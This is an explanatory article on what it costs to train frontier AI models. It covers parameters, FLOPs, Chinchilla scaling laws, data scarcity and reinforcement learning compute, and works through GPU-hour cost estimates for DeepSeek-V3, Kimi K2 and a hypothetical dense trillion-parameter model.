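# The cost of training frontier AI models, and why some companies stopped

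## What is a frontier model, and how is one built?

In 2024 the data-software company Databricks and the Chinese startup 01.AI each trained a large AI model from scratch. Databricks now adapts other developers' released models instead, and so does 01.AI, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (2026). Training costs in the field they left have been rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to an estimate in *Trends in AI* by the research group Epoch AI (last updated November 2026).

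Both companies trained foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models in existence at a given time, so a model can stop being a frontier model just because better ones appear.

As of December 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On November 17, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. These models are closed, meaning that customers can send them text and get text back, but only the developer has the model itself. Anyone can download and run an open-weight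 model, under the terms its developer sets. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOPs

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Training changes these numbers a little at a time so that the model's predictions improve. Large models have many parameters; the investor Tunguz put Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, at 2.8 trillion. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write text.

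A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers use it to count training compute, the total amount of calculation in a training run, and a rule of thumb gives a rough figure. To process one token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use, which makes two FLOPs. In training it must also work out how each parameter should change, and that takes about four more. So:

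training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use per token × number of tokens

A dense model uses every parameter for every token. Olmo 3, built largely at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is dense, and its larger version runs each token through all 32 billion of its parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, or sparse model, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its designers divide most of the model's layers into parallel blocks, called "experts", and add a small router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The parameters that process a token are called the active parameters.

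DBRX, which Databricks trained in 2024, is one example. According to *Introducing DBRX*, it has 16 experts and uses 4 of them for each token, so 36 billion of its 132 billion parameters are active at a time. Those figures fit a model with about 8 billion parameters in each expert, counted across all layers, and 4 billion in shared parts that every token passes through (16 × 8 + 4 = 132 and 4 × 8 + 4 = 36). Each token therefore takes about as much calculation as it would in a dense model of 36 billion parameters, although the chips must still hold all 132 billion in memory.

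Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about how they train their best models, so the well-documented examples come from other developers. A recent one is Beam, an open-weight model that the American startup Reflection described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, November 2026). The last column of the table below applies the rule of thumb.

| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Rough compute (FLOP) |
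|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Dense | 32 billion | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| DBRX (2024) | MoE, 4 of 16 experts | 132 billion | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Beam (2026) | MoE, 8 of 256 experts | 501 billion | 23 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Beam has almost four times as many parameters as DBRX but fewer active ones. It took more compute because Reflection trained it on twice as many tokens.

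### From web pages to a released model

The work starts with data. For Beam, Reflection gathered 245 billion web pages from commercial providers and Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. Reflection then trained small classifiers to sort these by subject and filtered each subject separately, because common filters discard a lot of good technical writing. Those filters would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the math, code and science pages that Reflection kept. After Reflection added code and scientific documents, the collection held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and the training run went through it 1.7 times on average. At this stage, a company pays for data, storage, processing, and the people who write and check the filters.

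Next come small trial runs. The full run costs too much to serve as an experiment, so developers test ideas on small models and extrapolate. Reflection trained a ladder of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and fitted a curve to the results:

L = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on, and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls toward a floor at c as compute rises. Suppose a new data mixture brings a small model to a certain loss. The curve gives the compute the old recipe would have needed to reach that loss, and dividing it by the compute used gives the gain in efficiency. Reflection treated differences under 5% as noise and adopted a change only if the gain held up on successive rungs of the ladder.

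Small models are an imperfect guide to how a large one will perform, since they often do no better than chance on hard math or coding questions. Ettinger and colleagues addressed this by measuring the probability a small model gave to the correct answer, which can rise well before the model gets any question right. Trial runs also tie up chips, which can sit idle between runs. In Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI*, an interview from June 2026, Ghodsi put spending on the DBRX cluster at about $20 million, of which only $4 million went to the run that produced the model. The rest went to smaller runs, idle time and mistakes.

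Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training stage. The model predicts the next token, and software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. The cost is mostly for chips and the electricity to run them, and it is usually priced in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. Ettinger and colleagues had 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 56 days, from the start of training to the evaluation of a finished model. That is 1.4 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at their assumed price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took about 47 of the 56 days, including two short phases at the end, one on higher-quality data and one on long documents.

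That $2.75 million excludes salaries, and the Olmo 3 paper has more than 60 authors. The figure includes electricity, which is normally part of a rental price. 01.AI also rented its GPUs. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot* that the company owned none. A developer with its own data center pays for power directly, and the largest centers now use nearly a gigawatt, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of roughly a million American homes.

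A GPU-hour also yields less calculation than a chip's specifications suggest. Reflection pre-trained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and even when training ran smoothly, it reached only about 21% of their theoretical speed. Chips spend much of their time moving data or waiting for one another, and crashes waste more time. Once the run ends, the money is a sunk cost, meaning the company cannot get it back however the model turns out.

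After pre-training, a model can continue text well but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers prepare it for use through post-training. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers may also use distillation, in which they train one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Post-training costs include examples, tasks and specialist staff.

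Post-training also requires chips, possibly more than pre-training does. It took about 9 of Olmo 3's 56 days. But Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks, at least 1.7 times the chip-hours of its pre-training. Reflection believes the run was among the largest by any developer of open models, so Beam may not be typical. Even so, a cost estimate that covers only pre-training could now miss more than half of the computing.

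Developers test a model throughout its development, and more intensively before release. They run it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and try to provoke harmful answers. Reflection assessed whether Beam could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it might escape human control. It also had two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, test the model. Outside testers and chip time both cost money. Ettinger and colleagues spent two days on one fine-tuning stage, including about 12 hours evaluating and combining candidate versions.

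The last stage is inference, running the trained model to serve users. It again takes chips, electricity and staff, but the spending grows with use and continues for as long as the company offers the model. Developers therefore work to make each token cheaper. Reflection stores Beam's parameters with fewer digits. It also trained a helper model of 1.9 billion parameters that drafts the next few tokens for Beam to check, which is faster than having Beam produce them one by one.

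### Four things a company can do

A company that wants a capable model in its products does not have to do all of this. It has four options, which it can combine.

It can pre-train a frontier model, which means paying for every stage above at the largest scale anyone has reached.

A company can pre-train a smaller model, using the same stages but fewer parameters or tokens. It still decides what data goes in. Olmo 3 is an example. The boundary between this option and the first is blurry and shifts. For example, Reflection describes Beam's reasoning as frontier-level but mostly compares the model with other open-weight ones.

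The third option is to post-train someone else's open-weight model, which skips pre-training and the web-scale data collection it requires. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks AI Research started with GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and used reinforcement learning to make it better at searching collections of documents. With ten parallel attempts at each question, the result matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model it was compared with. The test was Databricks' own and covered only this kind of search, so the result is evidence that post-training can help a model match a stronger one on a narrow task, but only weak evidence about general ability. In *Custom Models at Scale*, a 2026 Databricks interview, the company's chief AI scientist, Jonathan Frankle, said his team had built models for two of its products in a few weeks each, and that success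 in reinforcement learning is 90% a matter of data.

Finally, a company can pay for access to a closed model. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3.6 cents. The customer bears no training cost directly, but depends on a supplier that can change the price or withdraw the model. Withdrawals are routine. Microsoft's *Generative AI models maintenance policy* gives April 12, 2026 as the date when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was withdrawn from one Databricks service. Databricks's own model, DBRX, was withdrawn on April 30, 2025, with a Meta model as the recommended replacement.

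A company said to have "stopped building foundation models" may have given up only the first of these options, or the first two. 01.AI gave up the first and later the second. TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025) reported that the company would abandon pre-training trillion-parameter models, but Lee told KrASIA in January 2025 that it would keep developing models up to the size of Yi-Lightning, its main model of 2024. The Next Web reported that by July 2026 the company was no longer building foundation models of any size.

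## Why does each better model need so much more compute and data?

To stay at the frontier, a company has to make each training run much larger than the last, because a model's prediction error falls slowly as compute grows. Researchers measured this rate by training hundreds of smaller models and fitting formulas, called scaling laws, to the results. Reflection's curve for Beam is a simple example.

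### Bigger models or more text?

As a rule of thumb, training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With compute fixed, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied the trade-off between model size and data at OpenAI, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss follows a power law, meaning that multiplying a model's size by some factor always multiplies its loss by another fixed factor. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as the model had enough data. If only the parameters or only the data grew, the gains tailed off. They advised putting most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as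 many tokens. Models then grew quickly while their datasets did not. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and reached a different answer. Their experiments differed from the earlier ones in two main ways. The first was the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower the rate toward the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and took some readings partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, and skewed the comparison in favor of larger models. The second difference was that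 the 2022 models were generally larger. Most had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to reproducing the 2020 result by using the same learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters. This suggests the disagreement came from how the experiments were set up, not from chance.

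Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in one formula:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the loss.
- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/Nᵅ is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, N.
- B/Dᵝ is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited number of tokens, D.
- A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

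The five constants E, A, B, α and β have no theoretical values. Researchers find them by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

The fit implied that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

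### What the 2024 replication corrected

The advice was sound, but the published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of the dots in one of the original paper's charts, then refitted the formula. The published constants fit these points poorly. They also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20.

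The replication traced the problem to two mistakes. The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting software had also stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The corrected fit gives E = 1.817, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which supports the paper's main recommendation.

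### What ten times the compute buys

A developer can use the corrected constants to calculate what a larger budget would achieve. The last two rows of the table below show the results for Chinchilla scaled up in the best proportions. The total loss is the sum of E and the two extra terms.

| Model | Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
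| Gopher | about 1× | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Scaled-up Chinchilla | 10× | 230 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.054 | 0.050 | 1.921 |
| Scaled-up Chinchilla | 49× | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 0.041 | 0.038 | 1.896 |

Gopher's weakness is easy to see here, since most of its avoidable loss came from too little data.

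The part of the loss above E is called the reducible loss, because training can lower it. When a developer splits each budget well, both terms shrink in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β), or about 0.178. Ten times the compute divides the reducible loss by 10^0.178, or about 1.5, which cuts it by about a third. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49 times the compute. With the uncorrected constants, the exponent would be 0.155, and halving the reducible loss would take almost 90 times the compute. That exponent is the low end of the range that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives for Hoffmann and colleagues' results.

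These numbers are less certain than they look. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can lead to quite different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula. On one large set of runs, it predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error, though it did little better on the most distant points. The general advice is more reliable than the exact constants, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust. The formula also describes a fixed training recipe, and better algorithms can reach the same loss with less compute.

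*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterward. Reflection trained Beam on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, which makes sense for a developer that wants a model to be cheap to run.

### Why loss is an imperfect guide to value

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which doesn't directly measure how useful the model is to customers. Loss is the average prediction error over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text matter little. In a long calculation, one wrong digit barely changes the average but ruins the answer. Post-training can also make a model far more useful without improving its prediction of web text. Losses are also hard to compare between developers, because they depend on how each developer divides text into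 tokens.

Revenue is harder still to predict, because it also depends on what rival models can do, what they cost, and how cheaply the developer can serve its own. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla had only slightly lower loss than Gopher, but it was much cheaper to run because it had a quarter of the parameters. A developer can therefore predict with some confidence the loss it will get for a given budget, and still have little idea whether it will earn the money back.

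### How fast training runs have grown

Developers have kept scaling up anyway. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. If all of that compute had gone into pre-training, with the best balance of model size and data, reducible loss would have fallen by about 80% according to the corrected formula.

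The largest known training run as of December 2026 was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts it at almost 10²⁷ operations. That is about twice the compute of the previous record holder in Epoch AI's data, Elon Musk's Grok 4, about 300 times the pre-training compute of Beam, and about 48 times Bhatia's figure for GPT-4, from 2023. By the corrected formula, an increase of that last size halves the reducible loss once. It took OpenAI about three and a half years, a roughly threefold increase per year, which is somewhat slower than Epoch AI's trend for the field.

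Larger runs may already be under way. Musk said in April that two models, with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, were in training at the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Those figures are not enough to calculate the compute, which depends on the active parameters and the training tokens. Grok 5, which Musk had planned to release in the first quarter of 2026, was still not out in early December. In November, Musk conceded that the current version, Grok 4.8, was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so having one of the largest data centers has evidently not been enough to produce the best model.

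Compute has grown because companies have used more chips at once, run them for longer, and bought better ones. Better chips also explain why spending has grown more slowly than compute. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in compute by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs.

Two of these sources of growth could soon weaken. Longer runs contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Chip supply is also a constraint, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The top developers can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI expects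 that within a few years their share may be so large that their growth will depend on how fast the whole industry can add computing power.

### Will developers run out of text?

If model size and training data grow in equal proportion, each grows with the square root of compute. A dense model trained with 10²⁷ FLOPs at 20 tokens per parameter would have about 2.9 trillion parameters and need about 58 trillion tokens. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the number of tokens needed grows about 2.2-fold a year.

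Datasets have grown faster than this. They double about every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). Training models well past the 20-to-1 ratio probably accounts for some of the difference.

The supply of human writing is growing much more slowly than that. Longterm Wiki summarizes an Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good-quality human text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. If a training run started at 58 trillion tokens and the amount grew 2.2-fold a year, it would need the entire stock in about two years. The estimate of the stock is rough, but even a stock twice as large would add less than a year.

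One response is to train on the same text several times, as Reflection did when it went through Beam's dataset 1.7 times on average. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over the data worked almost as well as the same amount of fresh text. After that, each extra pass helped less, and eventually more compute brought no improvement. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 1,200 trillion, enough to last a little under two more years at the same rate of growth.

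Another response is synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. Shumailov and colleagues showed in a 2024 *Nature* paper that when each generation of models trains on the previous one's output, rare kinds of text disappear and quality degrades, a problem known as model collapse. But their main experiments discarded most or all of the original human data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the human data and added synthetic text to it, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, the collapse did not happen. Synthetic data seems safest where a program can check it, as with math problems and code, because developers can discard the wrong answers.

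Developers who run short of text can generate synthetic data, but this takes more compute. At two FLOPs per active parameter for each token, a model the size of Beam could generate 10 trillion tokens with about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 14% of what Beam's pre-training took. Using a larger, better model would take proportionally more compute, and so would discarding most of the output.

Developers can also pay for text that is not freely available. In 2024 OpenAI signed a licensing deal with the publisher News Corp, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Using text without permission can cost more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated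 copies was not. The settlement therefore reflects the cost of acquiring books illegally more than the cost of training on them, and it covered only past conduct.

### Reinforcement learning as a second place to spend compute

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text, because the model learns from its own attempts. Until recently, this training also used little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, only 3.75% of its pre-training compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two successive models, o1 and o3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the 2026 model as the product of "big bets" on both pre-training and reinforcement learning, but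 doesn't give the split.

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether developers could predict the returns, as they can for pre-training. They trained a dense model of 8 billion parameters on math problems and tracked the share of unseen problems it solved. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (Rₘₐₓ − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᵏ)

R is the share of problems solved after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute. R₀ is the share at the start, and Rₘₐₓ is the ceiling that R approaches. M is the compute needed to make half of the possible gain from R₀ to Rₘₐₓ, and k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 1, the model has made 50% of its possible gain at M, 91% at ten times M, and 99% at a hundred times M, so the second tenfold increase adds much less than the first.

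When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, it closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. Doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while several other popular techniques mostly changed how fast the model reached it. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, four times as many as its largest run.

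The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, so its ceiling isn't a limit on reinforcement learning in general. In the same study, a larger model reached a higher ceiling. A developer nearing the ceiling can raise it by pre-training a bigger model or collecting harder problems, both of which cost money.

It is also unclear how soon most developers will reach a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because the flattening usually appears only very late in training, beyond what most developers can afford. Extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in math, and less so in coding and planning. A company considering a tenfold increase would have to extrapolate much further. Over that range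 the two laws can predict very different results, and the company can't tell from existing data which one to believe.

Scaling up reinforcement learning now adds far more compute than it used to. When reinforcement learning took 4% as much compute as pre-training, a developer could multiply it by ten and increase total training compute by only about a third. For a model like Beam, where it takes about 1.7 times as much as pre-training, the same tenfold increase would make the total almost seven times as large.

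### Are the returns diminishing?

Measured by loss, the returns to more compute diminish. Starting from Chinchilla, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023. Kaplan and colleagues observed in 2020 that the curve would have to flatten eventually. If a model's value rose in proportion to the drop in its loss, each generation would be worth only slightly more than the last, despite costing many times more.

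Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reply that a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times. The longest task that the model can finish with probability s is:

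H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% the task can be 138 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. These three models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. But if customers pay for work by its length, as employers often do, the third model could be worth ten times as much as the first.

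Sinha and colleagues also tested this on real models. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for more turns. The formula's assumptions were too simple, though. Models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and the best model tested this way fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Making models larger did not stop earlier mistakes from leading to more, but training them to reason before answering did. GPT-5, a reasoning model, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

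The argument shows that diminishing returns in accuracy are compatible with large gains in usefulness, but those gains may still require a lot of compute. Suppose the error rate per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, which nobody has established. Ten times the compute would then cut errors by a third and make the longest feasible task only about 1.5 times as long. If compute grew fivefold a year, the longest feasible task would get about a third longer each year.

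Actual progress has been much faster. Sinha and colleagues cite the testing organization METR's finding that the length of software tasks frontier models can complete was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. So either errors on real tasks fall faster than loss does, or most of the improvement came from something other than larger pre-training runs. Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, suggests the second explanation. The best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, so some of the gain comes with higher inference costs.

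## What does it cost to train a trillion-parameter model once?

The computing for a single run at this size can cost about $4 million or well over $100 million, depending mainly on how many of the trillion parameters the model uses for each token.

### Turning FLOPs into dollars

A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOPs per second it could do if it never had to wait. Utilization is the share of that peak that goes into training the model. Multiplying the two, and then multiplying by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, gives the FLOPs in one GPU-hour. So:

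GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 990 trillion FLOPs per second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training. The H800, a version Nvidia made for China, has the same peak but moves data more slowly. At 40% utilization, either chip does about 1.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in an hour. A typical rental price is $2 an hour.

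According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens using H800 GPUs.

- Compute: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs
- Chip time: about 2.1 million GPU-hours
- Cost: about $4 million

The second case is a hypothetical dense model with a trillion parameters. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 20 trillion tokens.

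- Compute: 6 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs
- Chip time: about 84 million GPU-hours
- Cost: about $170 million

The dense model costs about 40 times as much because it uses 31 times as many parameters for each token and trains on 1.3 times as many tokens. The total number of parameters, the figure usually given in headlines, doesn't appear in the cost formula.

With 2,048 chips, the first run would take six weeks and the dense model's run almost five years. To train the dense model in six weeks, a developer would need about 83,000 chips.

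### Would the two models be equally capable?

K2 probably doesn't match the dense trillion-parameter model. The corrected Chinchilla formula, which describes dense models, gives a reducible loss of about 0.06 for that model and about 0.14 for a dense model with 32 billion parameters trained on K2's 15.5 trillion tokens. An MoE model like K2 should fall somewhere between these, since it does the same amount of calculation per token as the smaller model but has many more parameters.

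Moonshot measured how much the additional parameters help, using small models with 8 active experts and different total numbers of experts. To reach the same loss as a model with 384 experts, a model with 64 needed 1.69 times as much compute, and one with 256 needed 1.15 times as much. Adding more experts therefore helps less and less, and the savings are far smaller than the fortyfold difference in cost.

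A more expensive run doesn't guarantee a better model, though. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, with DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 37 billion active parameters. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours and DeepSeek used 2.788 million, about one-eleventh as many, yet DeepSeek's model performed as well or better. DeepSeek's model also came out later and had other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the MoE design.

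### Checking the method against DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published its GPU-hours, which makes it possible to test the formula. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks them down as follows, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
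| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the rule of thumb. At 40% utilization, that would take 2.3 million GPU-hours and cost $4.6 million. The estimate is about 13% too low for pre-training, and DeepSeek's actual utilization by this measure was about 35%.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with its own formulas and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It estimated the cost at only $2.9 million, which implies a price of less than $1.20 per GPU-hour. Estimates with nearly the same chip time can therefore differ by a factor of two in cost because of the hourly price.

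Some people have doubted DeepSeek's numbers. These checks show that the figure is reasonable for a model of this design, but they don't prove that the company reported its chip time accurately.

The $5.6 million is still much less than DeepSeek spent to develop the model. The company said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distilling from one of its R1 models, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model. The total also assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, so it estimates what the run would have cost to rent, not what DeepSeek paid.

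A similar number, $4.6 million, circulated for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's reasoning model. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that this was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it was research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). The number is close to the $4 million estimate above, so it may well be reasonable for one pre-training run, but by Yang's account one run is only part of the cost.

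### What newer models would cost

Moonshot and DeepSeek have both built larger models since. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. According to the Chinese news article *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, from 华尔街见闻, Moonshot did not disclose the number of training tokens, the chips or the GPU-hours. Any cost estimate therefore has to assume how much text the model was trained on.

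DeepSeek gives the sizes of its two V4 models, and The Decoder reports that the company trained them on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. The table below also uses 33 trillion for Kimi K3, and applies the same 40% utilization and $2 an hour throughout.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 million | $3.5 million |
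| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 million | $4 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 million | $14 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | $29 million |
| Dense model (hypothetical) | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 84 million | $170 million |

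If Moonshot trained K3 on only as much text as K2, the cost would be about $14 million. Either way, K3 probably cost several times as much to pre-train as K2. Moonshot estimates that K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, so it gets more ability from the same compute. The company seems to have used that gain to build a better model rather than to spend less.

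Such gains can also make a model cheaper to train. By these estimates, pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than pre-training DeepSeek-V3. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2, which came after V3, on a wide range of benchmarks. On one test of understanding long documents, V4-Flash scored 44.7, compared with 40.2 for V3.2 and 51.5 for V4-Pro. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but under the same conditions for all three models.

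Newer chips need fewer hours for the same work. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. Its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or 860,000 GPU-hours. A B200 has a bit more than twice the peak speed of an H100, so at 40% utilization those hours would provide 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, nearly as much as Kimi K2's pre-training used. Even at $4 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $3.4 million.

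### How far off could these estimates be?

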